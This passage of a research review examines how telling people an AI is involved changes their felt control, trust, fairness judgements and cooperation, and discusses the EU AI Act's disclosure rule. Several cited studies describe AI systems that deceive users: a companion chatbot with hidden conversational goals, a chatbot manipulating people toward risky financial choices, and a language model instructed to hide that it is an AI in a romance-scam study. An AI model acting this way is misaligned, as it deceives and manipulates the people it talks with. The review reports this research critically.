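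Felt control may also depend on success. Wen and colleagues had a program ignore people's wrong key presses. When the dot took 400 or 700 milliseconds to respond, this help made people faster and raised their ratings of control. At 100 milliseconds, it changed neither. The participants had been told beforehand that the dot would sometimes be out of their control, which was about as vague as the announcement to the cart players. If cart players judged their impact mainly by how well they did, the two groups would have felt similar impact because they performed similarly, even if every informed player was constantly thinking about the AI.

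An experiment could separate forgetting from these other explanations. Researchers would tell every team about the AI at the start, but for half the teams they would also keep a notice on both players' screens saying that an AI was moving the cart too. If a single announcement has little effect because players forget it, those who see the notice should report less impact. If activity or success sustains their sense of control, the notice should make little difference. Each player would need to rate their impact alone, before anyone else mentioned the AI, and the researchers would need to report results for coaches and influencers separately.

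## Told partway through, or not told of a change

In the cart game, Boulard and colleagues told half of the players about the AI before they began and the other half in the final interview, so nobody found out partway through the session. Foffano and Thue came closer to testing that. They told half of their *Mario Kart* players about an AI between the practice rounds and the main races, and then asked everyone how much agency they had felt.

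### An AI manager in *Mario Kart*

*Mario Kart Wii* has what Foffano and Thue call an AI manager, a program that adjusts the running game to change the player's experience. It hands out power-ups according to each driver's position. Drivers at the back tend to get rockets and stars, which help them catch up, while the leaders tend to get bananas and green shells. It may also change how well the computer-controlled opponents drive, but no full public description of the manager exists.

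The manager never steers the player's kart, so it is not a co-player like the model in the cart game. Learning about the manager should therefore affect players' self-efficacy more than their effectance.

The players were 28 students at Reykjavik University, 14 men and 14 women. They first drove two or three practice rounds against 11 computer opponents. The researcher then told half of them that an AI manager "adjusts how the game works" to suit the player's ability. Everyone raced twice more, first trying to stay in last place and then trying to win, to experience both extremes of the manager's behaviour. They then answered 11 questions about effectance, controllability and self-efficacy on a scale from 1 to 5. The researcher read the same sentence about the manager to the other half only after they had answered the questions.

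Both groups then rated 15 statements about what the manager might control, such as the power-ups or the opponents' skill. The table gives the average ratings, with the published spreads in brackets. "Midway" players heard about the manager before the main races, and "late" players heard about it after the agency questions.

| | Men, late | Men, midway | Women, late | Women, midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
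| Effectance | 3.70 (0.57) | 3.60 (1.32) | 3.71 (0.22) | 3.64 (1.32) |
| Controllability | 3.50 (0.46) | 3.42 (0.81) | 3.07 (0.40) | 2.75 (0.30) |
| Self-efficacy | 3.93 (0.64) | 4.28 (1.60) | 4.14 (0.57) | 3.33 (0.43) |
| Manager's power | 3.20 (0.61) | 3.28 (0.52) | 3.36 (0.26) | 3.28 (0.55) |

Effectance, the measure closest to the sense of impact, was almost the same among players who knew about the manager while racing and those who found out afterwards. Self-efficacy was 0.35 points higher among men who knew while racing than among men who didn't, and 0.81 points lower among women who knew than among women who didn't. Both groups thought the manager had about the same amount of power.

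The interviews partly matched the self-efficacy ratings. Six women said they felt less proud, less competent or less confident in judging their own abilities, while three men felt more competent. Seven men but only two women planned to use what they had learned about the manager in their next game.

Foffano and Thue also looked at how closely the three kinds of agency went together, using correlations.

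| | Late: men / women / all | Midway: men / women / all |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance and self-efficacy | 0.84 / 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Effectance and controllability | 0.82 / 0.31 / 0.60 | −0.10 / −0.06 / −0.09 |
| Self-efficacy and controllability | 0.41 / 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.51 |

The link between effectance and controllability disappeared in the group that knew about the manager. Foffano and Thue suggest that these players still saw that their actions had consequences, but were no longer sure whether to credit themselves or the manager. If so, this would be a form of discounting that the average ratings do not show.

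### What 14 people per group can show

Foffano and Thue ran no significance tests and warn readers not to generalise. In their abstract, they say only that the results "hint" at a change in self-efficacy that depends on gender, and even that claim may be too strong.

The women's drop in self-efficacy is the strongest result. If each group had seven women and the published spreads are standard deviations, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the table covers three kinds of agency for men and women separately, which makes six comparisons, and a standard correction for that many would require a figure below 0.8%.

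The reported standard deviations are also doubtful. Foffano and Thue give values of 6 and 4.5 for a question about gaming experience with answers from 1 to 7, but with 14 people in each group, the largest possible value is about 3.1. If they published variances by mistake, the women's result would arise by chance about 5% of the time, before any correction.

The problem with the men's result is that Foffano and Thue excluded people who already knew about the manager from only one group. They removed two men from the late group but kept five people in the midway group. People who know how *Mario Kart* assigns its power-ups are probably keener players, so this could create a difference in self-efficacy even if the announcement had no effect.

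The sample is too small to show much about effectance. Averaged over men and women, the group that knew scored about 0.1 points lower, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 0.9 points lower to 0.7 points higher. With 14 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for one sentence to produce. The disappearance of the correlation could also be due to chance, since two groups of this size would differ that much by chance about 8% of the time.

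The study shows that a researcher can announce an AI between two parts of a session with little difficulty. It would have been more informative if players had also answered the agency questions after practice, because each player's later answers could then have been compared with their earlier ones.

### When control changes without notice

Foffano and Thue's players learned about something that had been in the game all along. In the opposite case, people get a different partner, human or AI, without being told. Whether their sense of impact adjusts may depend on whether they notice the change.

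Zhang and colleagues tested this in virtual reality. Each of 24 participants interviewed four virtual humans, asking each the same five questions. Before each interview, an experimenter said whether a person or a computer program controlled the virtual human, and this was true when the interview began. In two of the four interviews, control switched between the person and the program after the second answer. The software blended the movements in less than half a second.

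Afterwards, participants rated who had seemed to be in control, from 1 (computer program) to 7 (real human). They also rated their sense of co-presence (the feeling of being with somebody) and how much they liked the virtual human. The table gives the medians.

| Controller for questions 1–2, as announced | Controller for questions 3–5 | Who seemed in control | Liking | Co-presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
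| Program | Program | 3.83 | 4.33 | 5.25 |
| Program | Human | 4.67 | 5.00 | 5.92 |
| Human | Program | 5.67 | 4.67 | 5.50 |
| Human | Human | 6.17 | 6.00 | 6.33 |

The virtual human seemed more human to people when a person controlled it at the start of the interview than when a program did, even when the program later gave three of the five answers (p = 0.038 for the two interviews with a switch).

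Participants instead tended to like an interview more when a human controlled more of it. When two interviews began the same way, they preferred the one that ended with a human (p = 0.023 after a program start and p = 0.017 after a human start). Co-presence followed the same order, but the difference was significant only after a human start. In the interviews with more human control, that control also came later, so participants may have just remembered the ending best.

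Participants then learned that control might have switched during an interview. They watched recordings of all four interviews and moved a slider between "Computer Program" (0) and "Real Human" (1) to show who they thought was in control at each moment. When the program took over from the human, a typical participant's average slider position went from 0.55 to 0.63, slightly further towards "human". When the human took over from the program, it went from 0.50 to 0.51. Neither change was significant, so participants did not detect the switch even though they knew control might have switched.

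### Why beliefs hardly moved

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that people updated their beliefs, but some updating may have occurred. After a switch, questionnaire ratings were 0.84 points higher in one case and 0.5 points lower in the other than in the matching interview without a switch. Both shifts were towards the new controller. Neither was significant (p = 0.163 for both), but an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a partial change of mind.

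It is also unclear whether people anchored on the announcement or on who controlled the first two answers, because the two always matched. Separating their effects would require some interviews in which the announcement was false from the start.

A simpler explanation is that the switch gave people very little to go on. The "program" played back speech and gestures that the experimenter had recorded earlier, and in the human-controlled parts the same experimenter spoke from the same script. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Each new clue changes the odds as follows:

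new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue with a human / chance of the clue with a program)

Suppose someone is 95% sure that a human is in control, or odds of 19 to 1. If each of the next three answers is 1.2 times as likely to come from a program as from a human, the odds fall to 19 / 1.2³ = 11 to 1, and the person should still be 92% sure. If each answer is three times as likely to come from a program, the odds fall to 19 / 3³ = 0.7 to 1, and the person should be only 41% sure. Someone who keeps believing the announcement may therefore be reasoning well from weak evidence.

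The interviews suggest the announcement also changed how some people interpreted the clues. One participant looked for mismatches between lips and speech after hearing that a program was in control. Another said believing a human was in control may have made pauses look like thinking. Participants took smooth movement as a sign of a human, except for one who found it "too smooth" and thought it suggested a computer. If people interpret new evidence to fit what they have heard, the effect of an early disclosure could last even when the later evidence is quite good.

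Other evidence also suggests that behaviour can be a poor guide to who is in control. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment, 50 people watched eight clips of a humanoid robot, each 5 to 40 seconds long. A person controlled the robot's voice, face and gestures in some clips, and an AI system with a cloned voice controlled them in others. On a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human), the average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by only 0.34 points (90% confidence interval −0.98 to 1.67). Viewers could not question the robot or see how it responded to them, so people who interact with it for longer might do better.

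People who are not told about an AI may still suspect that one is present. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of participants in online discussion groups without an AI believed that someone in their group was one. An uninformed comparison group may therefore include many people who already suspect what the informed group is told.

None of these experiments measured people's own sense of impact. An unannounced change might be easier to notice in a shared task, because a new partner can also change what happens when the person acts. But if the partner helps, people may miss even a large change. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment*, people with no control over a shared arm still felt some control when both partners had the same target. Similarly, if a program took over a cursor and kept moving it where the person wanted, the person might not notice and might still believe they were moving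 it.

### A chatbot that had goals

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) covers both a silent change and a late disclosure. For about a month, 22 adults chatted with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a human friend. Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI, but they did not know that it pursued hidden goals in each conversation or that it had two strategies. It either kept digging into a subject or got "bored" and changed the subject.

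The researchers switched the chatbot's strategy on fixed dates without telling participants, and 18 of the 22 participants used it under both strategies. People noticed differences in the behaviour of the chatbot, called Day, but had trouble identifying the cause. Some explained a change in human terms, saying, for example, that Day was "having an off day".

In the final interview, participants went through their own conversations and some of other people's. The researchers then showed them Day's goals, its notes on how to talk to them, its stored memories and its psychological profile of them. According to Yun and colleagues, this changed how all 22 saw Day's part in the conversations. One said it made Day look like "the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought it didn't matter, because nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum.

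The reactions most relevant to the sense of impact were about Day's apparent responses to the user. Many participants had thought that Day was learning from them. One believed that it had learned not to dig deeper, then found out that this version of Day never dug deeper. Half of the participants looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to respond to them, and three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour in the hope of influencing Day, which had apparently been following a fixed plan.

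Yet 16 of the 22 still credited Day with responding to them, and participants still described it as wanting and deciding things. The disclosure seems to have changed how they explained particular moments more than their overall impression. Yun and colleagues did not collect ratings before and after the disclosure, so we cannot tell how much anyone's sense of control changed. Some follow-up questions also invited participants to report a change, such as whether Day felt "more or less agentic" once they had seen its programming.

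Before they saw any goals, half of the participants had felt at times that Day "had its own agenda". The disclosure partly confirmed their suspicion.

### A warning after the third reply

In several recent experiments with useful methods, researchers told people something new about an AI during or just after a task. The clearest example of an interruption is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also named the kind of pressure in the latest reply and marked earlier replies that had used such tactics. The other 250 saw no notice.

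Participants rated the truth of a relevant statement before and after the conversation. The ratings of those who saw the notice moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. A notice partway through can therefore change how people respond to an AI, at least when it explains how to interpret the next message. The announcement in the cart game gave players no comparable guidance.

Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's intentions, not its identity, and did not ask how much people felt they had influenced the conversation. They also gave the people they informed a short tutorial and labeled later manipulative replies, while the comparison group continued without a break. A test of felt control would need to separate the effect of the news from the effect of stopping to think, which this experiment was not meant to do.

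*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) provides a better model for measuring the change. In the study, 261 people read texts and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain share of each text, from 0% to 100%, and asked the same questions again. AI had in fact written all the texts, so the material was the same whatever readers were told. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likeability generally fell in the second round.

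The readers who heard "0%" show how much ratings drift when people answer the same questions twice. They are not a neutral group, though, because anyone who had suspected AI also learned something from hearing that there was none.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted with one human and one AI partner before the researchers revealed which was which. The researchers then asked whether the AI had seemed human and what participants had liked about it, but not who had directed the conversation.

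Some governments now require disclosure during use. MSUToday (2026) describes a New York law requiring companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that they are not talking to a human, and a narrower Californian law that focuses on minors. The researchers quoted there say that strong evidence for such reminders is lacking. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius doubts that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Because most users already know what the reminders tell them, studying their effects could show whether forgetting about an AI matters, but not what happens when people first find out.

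### How to test a disclosure partway through

A decisive experiment would use a task with real shared control, such as moving a cursor together with a program. Participants would start without being told they had a partner. Halfway through, the task would pause and everyone would rate their impact, then read a message. One group would read that an AI was also moving the cursor, another that a person in the next room was, and a third only that they were halfway through. Everyone would then rate their impact again before continuing.

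The neutral group shows how much ratings change without any news. The effect of the news is

effect of the AI news = change in the AI group − change in the neutral group

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average ratings fall by 0.2 points in the neutral group, 0.6 in the human group and 0.9 in the AI group. Hearing about an AI partner would then lower ratings by an extra 0.7 points compared with the neutral group, with 0.4 points coming from learning that anyone else was involved and 0.3 from learning that it was an AI. Without the human group, researchers might attribute all 0.7 points to the partner being an AI.

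The same program would have to move the cursor in all three groups, before and after the message. Collier and colleagues found that people felt less control as a robot helped more, so even a small change in the program's share could be mistaken for an effect of the message. *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, by Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues, is a precedent for using one kind of partner under several labels. Algorithms ran all of the teammates in its online team task, and the researchers varied how they presented these teammates.

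Even if the program stays the same, someone who has just heard about an AI might let it do more of the work and feel less control for that reason. The second rating should therefore come before play resumes, when only the person's beliefs have changed. A third rating at the end would show whether the effect lasts. In the circle-tracing experiment by Jomura and colleagues, joint agency with a known program fell over about ten trials, so each half of the task should be longer than that.

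Asking for ratings before the message might affect the results. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated questions can interrupt an experience and reveal what an experiment is about. People may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent. To check for these effects, half of each group could skip the first rating. Questions about who was moving the cursor should wait until the end, because asking earlier would suggest that somebody else was moving it.

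Participants should rate their impact, their control and their sense of acting together separately. Researchers could also measure intentional binding by including occasional keypresses that each produce a tone. Le and colleagues found that binding and ratings of control moved in opposite directions, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

In another group, the program could take a larger share of control halfway through, while participants read only the neutral message. If their ratings fell, they would have sensed the change without being told about it. If their ratings stayed the same but ratings in the AI group fell, people would be responding more to what they were told than to how much control they had.

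The experiment would need far more people than Foffano and Thue had. Smith and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups takes about 130 people in each. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the message can reduce this number:

people per group = 130 × 2 × (1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the two ratings. If r is 0.7, each group needs 78 people who answer both times. The difference between the human and AI labels is likely to be smaller than the effect of learning that one has a partner. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, or 312 per group.

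## What disclosure does to trust, fairness and cooperation

Someone who learns that an AI is moving the same cursor may reconsider how much they contributed to the result, and may also wonder whether to rely on the AI, whether the game was fair and whether to cooperate. Researchers have measured trust, perceived fairness and cooperation much more often than the sense of impact, mostly in games where each player makes separate choices.

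People usually learn from a disclosure both that their partner is an AI and how capable it is. Both can move trust and felt impact in different directions. When a person and an AI share control of a cart to balance a pole, a player who hears that the AI is an expert at the task may rely on it more and take less credit, while one who hears that it is barely trained may do the opposite.

Simply being told that an opponent is an AI can lead people to expect it to be capable. Schneier's *Human Trust of AI Agents* cites an experiment with a game in which each player picks a number and tries to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If everyone reasons this through, they all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them chose zero, so they probably expected the models to reason well.

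People can also judge how able a machine is fairly independently of what they think it is. Miederer (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 1,191 effect sizes from customer service research and found that people can see an automated agent as warm or competent without first seeing it as humanlike.

### A superhuman opponent

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, looked at both messages together. They had 32 people play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build and command armies in real time. The players ranged from novices to people in the top 10% of their region at similar games. Some knew they faced a superhuman AI, some faced one without knowing, and the rest faced an apparently human-level opponent.

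Afterwards, players rated the opponent's fairness, toxicity and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Toxicity meant how hostile or demeaning the opponent seemed, and trustworthiness included whether players would play it again. The table shows the average ratings for the superhuman AI.

| Players | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
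| Intermediate | 4.25 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| Expert | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4.60 |

Players at every skill level thought the AI was less fair when they knew about its abilities, but novices and experts who knew also trusted it more. These reactions are compatible, since a person can want a rematch with a brilliant opponent and still think the match was uneven. Toxicity ratings averaged 2.60 among players who knew and 2.00 among those who did not. The human-level opponent got the highest rating, 3.67.

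These averages are very uncertain. The 32 people were divided among nine combinations of skill and opponent, fewer than four per combination on average, so one unusual player could change an average by a whole point.

Most of the study's data came from simulated players. Chua and colleagues had Google's Gemini model answer as invented "personas", each with a skill level, habits and biases. Disclosure raised the personas' fairness ratings, from 1.85 to 3.65 among the less experienced and from 1.55 to 3.45 among experts, the opposite of its effect on real players. Their trust also rose, and their toxicity ratings fell. The study is unclear about which opponent the uninformed personas faced, because its main table lists their averages under the human-level opponent while the text attributes some of them to the superhuman one. The text also describes some rises as falls.

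The participants in the language-model scenario were all personas simulated by a language model. They asked factual, ethical and creative questions of an assistant that was sometimes wrong or subtly hostile. When the assistant claimed advanced abilities, trust rose from 3.50 to 4.45 among less experienced personas and fell from 2.05 to 1.35 among experts. This result shows only how a language model simulates experts, though real experts may well be suspicious of such claims too.

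Chua and colleagues also report that experts who knew about the AI's powers decided it was unbeatable and tried to prolong the match rather than win. If real players often do this, disclosure could reduce their actual impact as well as their sense of it.

### Human and AI teammates

Players also cared whether their teammates were human in *Left Them 4 Dead* (2017), an experiment using a cooperative game in which a small team fights off zombies. They could not always tell, and the experiment involved deception, so their beliefs about their teammates could be wrong. In interviews, players suggested that believing they were playing with people could improve the experience. They treated computer-controlled teammates partly as people, but with fewer rights.

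This fits the finding by Jomura and colleagues that a "program" label weakens the sense of "we did it". But the evidence from the zombie game is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much the belief mattered.

A partner can also be a person with an AI adviser. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, studied this with 484 people in two games. In the *trust game*, the first player could end the game with 10 points each or trust the second player, who then either split the winnings at 15 points each or took 30 and left nothing. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players chose at the same time:

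- If both cooperated, each got 20 points.
- If both defected, each got 10.
- If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the other got nothing.

In some pairs, one player could consult a chatbot, and both players knew who had it. The clearest evidence about disclosure comes from the unassisted players in the prisoner's dilemma, because the chatbot could affect their choice only through what they knew or guessed about it. They cooperated 34% of the time, compared with 36% for players in the same role when nobody had a chatbot.

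The assisted players cooperated 28% of the time, compared with 48% without a chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is too large to dismiss. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowing about a partner's AI doesn't change cooperation than that having an AI doesn't change it.

Knowing about the AI did affect people's opinions. In the prisoner's dilemma, unassisted players saw people with AI help as about 0.6 standard deviations more competitive than assisted players saw them. Trust game players rated the game's fairness at 64 out of 100 when nobody had AI, 67 when the first player had it and 53 when the second player had it. Help for the second player may have seemed least fair because that player can take everything.

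Second players who got to move also expected less cooperation when the first player had AI (53% expected it, compared with 82% when nobody had AI). Only 69 people answered this question, and the paper is inconsistent about what happened when the second player had the AI. The published chart shows that 43% expected cooperation, but the discussion describes an increase.

### The cost of honesty

People may cooperate less with a bot when they are told it is a bot. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses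 and punishes prolonged defection.

People cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. A bot that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than a real person, and disclosing that it was a bot removed this advantage.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but in the second and third rounds people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had behaved the same way. The difference then lasted until the end of the 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 other people that players do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice made almost no difference.

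Part of the lasting gap probably came from the bot's own reactions. S++ has an "aspiration level", the payoff it treats as acceptable, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when the bot earns less. As it falls, the bot becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. People defected more against honest bots, so those bots' aspiration levels fell further. By the later rounds, people were reacting to the bot's changed behaviour as well as to its label.

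The drop in cooperation was smaller in *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Thirty people played 50 rounds against each of three supposed opponents, all of which were really the language model GPT-4 Turbo. They cooperated 54% of the time with the "human" and about 48% with both the "language model" and the "rule-based AI". They also took about 14% longer to decide when playing the "human" than when playing the "language model".

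The difference came mainly from men, who cooperated 58% of the time with the "human", 51% with the "language model" and 42% with the "rule-based AI". The overall averages imply that the figures for women were about 50%, 44% and 53%. The study had 15 men and 15 women, so this pattern needs replication, but it suggests that different machine labels may have different effects.

### Distrust or exploitation?

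People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel freer to take advantage of it. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found evidence for the second explanation in single-round games. People expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Bazazi et al. (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, also describe people as more likely to exploit AI agents than humans.

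If exploitation is the main reason, reassuring people about the AI will not help much. Hearing that a bot is cooperative won't deter someone who already expects it to cooperate and plans to profit from that. This may be one reason the advice from Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues failed.

In a repeated game, exploiting a partner who retaliates is usually a bad strategy. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Players got 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

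These payoffs make it possible to work out how much trust a player needs. Suppose a player is choosing between defecting every time and cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting for the rest of the game. Suppose too that the partner follows the second plan with probability p and otherwise always defects. The expected points are

cooperate until betrayed = 150p + 68 × (1 − p)

always defect = 105p + 85 × (1 − p)

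Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if p, the probability that the AI cooperates, is more than 17/62, or about 27%. A player could therefore think that the AI will probably defect and still do better by cooperating.

People who could not chat with the AI cooperated in only 49% of rounds, although it opened nearly every game by cooperating. Those who chatted with it once before each game cooperated in 84% of rounds, and those who chatted before every round in 85%. People who chatted before every round with a human partner cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, so there was no sign that people cooperated less because their partner was a machine.

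The AI and human groups differed in more than the label, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, while human partners were less dependable. People had 120 seconds per chat with the AI but 40 with a human, and Anwar and Georgalos ran the two groups in different laboratories. They also had no group playing with humans without chat, so we can't tell whether chat removed a penalty or there was none to begin with. The experiment does show that people can cooperate at a high rate with a partner disclosed as an AI.

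People also seemed to watch the AI less closely. With a human partner, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. With the AI, none seemed to do this, and an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human. Because defection was rare, it is hard to tell from these estimates who trusted their partner unconditionally and who simply never had that trust tested.

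### Learning what to expect from an AI

Labels can also help people learn how AI partners behave. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people chose partners from groups that included language-model bots. The bots behaved more generously than the humans, but people did not favour them when their identity was hidden, because they often attributed the bots' good behaviour to humans and the humans' bad behaviour to bots. When the bots were labelled, people chose them less often at first but more often later, as they learned how each kind of partner behaved.

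In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, people did not overcome their prejudice in 50 rounds. But each person played with a single partner and had no other kind to compare it with. A choice of labelled partners may allow people to correct a mistaken expectation.

*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. A general warning that some partners may be AIs might therefore reduce cooperation less than a label on each one, but it would not help people learn which partners to trust.

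### Presence, liking and behaviour

Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) combined 20 virtual reality studies in which 911 participants believed that either a person or a computer was controlling a virtual human. Participants who thought a person was in control reported more social presence, the sense of being with somebody, by 0.65 standard deviations. The average participant in that group felt more presence than about 74% of those who thought a computer was in control. The group that believed a person was in control also rated the virtual human more favourably, by 0.30 standard deviations.

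Behaviour did not differ reliably. Felnhofer and colleagues suggest that beliefs about the controller affect deliberate responses but not automatic ones. This could explain why the results differ from those of the prisoner's dilemma, in which people deliberately choose whether to cooperate. Research in virtual reality often measures responses that people hardly think about, such as where they look.

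An earlier meta-analysis described by Zhang and colleagues also found that people respond more strongly to virtual humans they believe a person controls. Among studies on ordinary screens, the effect was larger for objective measures than for self-reports, and larger in cooperative and competitive tasks than in neutral ones. The conclusion that labels do not affect behaviour may therefore apply only to some kinds of behaviour.

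A computer label can also be an advantage. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment in which people told a virtual interviewer more about themselves when they thought a computer controlled it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give a bot negative feedback because they don't have to worry about embarrassing anyone.

### AI help that does not exist

In a sham-AI study, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when none is. Because no AI is involved, any effect must come from the belief. Earlier examples, such as the word puzzles and the computer mice, showed that the belief raises people's expectations but only sometimes changes their performance.

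These experiments provide little evidence about felt control. In *Whose mind is it anyway?*, Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap with existing brain recordings from 27 people. In a card game, participants turned over cards to win points until they hit a losing card. In one condition, they believed a system was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing. In the other, they knew it was off. No such system existed. The game was also rigged, so their scores could not show whether the belief helped.

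Afterwards, 14 people said they had fully believed in the system, 11 had minor suspicions, one had not believed in it and one did not answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement that the system had improved their performance at 4.11 on average. Villa and colleagues count this as a significant perceived improvement, but they compared it with 3. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average is close to neutral.

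The brain recordings are even harder to interpret. Villa and colleagues measured the strength of two brain rhythms, alpha and low beta, which earlier research had linked to the sense of agency. Both were slightly stronger when people believed that the AI was on. The researchers conclude that this belief reduced people's sense of agency. But one of the studies they rely on linked stronger rhythms to a greater sense of agency, which would imply the opposite. Their discussion also describes the rhythms as weaker with the supposed AI, which contradicts their results.

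Nobody asked the participants how much control they felt. Attention and mental effort also affect these rhythms, and a winning card changed alpha about ten times as much as the belief that an AI was involved. The recordings therefore suggest that this belief can affect brain activity, but they don't show whether it makes people feel less in control. A single rating of control after each condition would have been more informative.

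### The duty to disclose

European law requires the first of the two messages. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act makes two exceptions. Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in that situation. The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, subject to safeguards, unless the public uses them to report a crime. The rule is clearly meant for systems like customer-service chatbots. It is less clear whether a program that steadies a cart while someone else steers it "interacts directly"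 with that person.

The argument against always disclosing is that people may lose something they value. In the 2019 experiment, people who cooperated more also earned more, with bots as well as with humans. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask people for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a policy that allowed the deception. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, which helped juries choose better players.

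Disguising a bot is only partly comparable to screening musicians at an orchestra audition. The jury knows what the screen hides, but a person talking to a disguised bot may not know that anything is hidden. The screen also protects musicians from discrimination, but as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues accept, there is no need to be fair to a machine.

The case for disclosure is strongest when the interests of the AI, or of the people running it, conflict with the user's. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* investigated romance scams by having 22 people chat for a week with a human and a language model instructed never to admit it was an AI. They trusted the model more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. They complied with its request 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human. Greater cooperation does not benefit people if it makes them easier to cheat. Criminals will ignore a duty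 to disclose, but honest companies can also want things from users that are not in the users' interest.

Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hopes people will have a default "right to know" that they are dealing with a bot, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also calls for more research on how disclosed and undisclosed bots affect people.

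On balance, the evidence favours the duty to disclose. The ten-point drop in cooperation occurred with a bot that could not talk, and people who chatted openly with GPT-5.2 cooperated at least as much as people who chatted with a human. Labels may also help people find trustworthy partners. Disclosure could still reduce cooperation substantially when people interact with an AI too briefly to learn how it behaves.

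Article 50 does not require providers to tell users how capable the AI is, although the StarCraft players' reactions suggest that this may matter for trust and fairness. It also does not require providers to explain how much of a shared result the AI produced, which a person would need to know to judge their own impact.

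## Responsibility and oversight when an AI acts on instructions

In most experiments so far, people acted alongside a machine. People who use an AI agent give it an instruction and leave it to do the work, often in many steps that they never see. They know from the start that an AI is involved, so any later discovery is usually about which choices it made for them. Whether they still feel that the result is theirs could affect how closely they check it and whether they accept the blame if something goes wrong.

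### Telling a computer what to do

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) reports two online experiments. In the first, participants pressed a key, which sounded a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. In one condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the voice named the same direction. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. After each of 120 trials, participants estimated one of the three time gaps between these events.

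The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed data from 35. They adjusted the errors in people's estimates for the length of the real gap. The adjusted errors were below zero for the gap between keypress and beep, which suggests intentional binding. They were close to zero for the gap between beep and voice (p = 0.333) and above zero for the gap between voice and movement (p = 0.005). Choosing the direction made no difference (p = 0.87). Didion and colleagues concluded that participants felt agency over the beep but not over the square's movement. The result for the voice was inconclusive.

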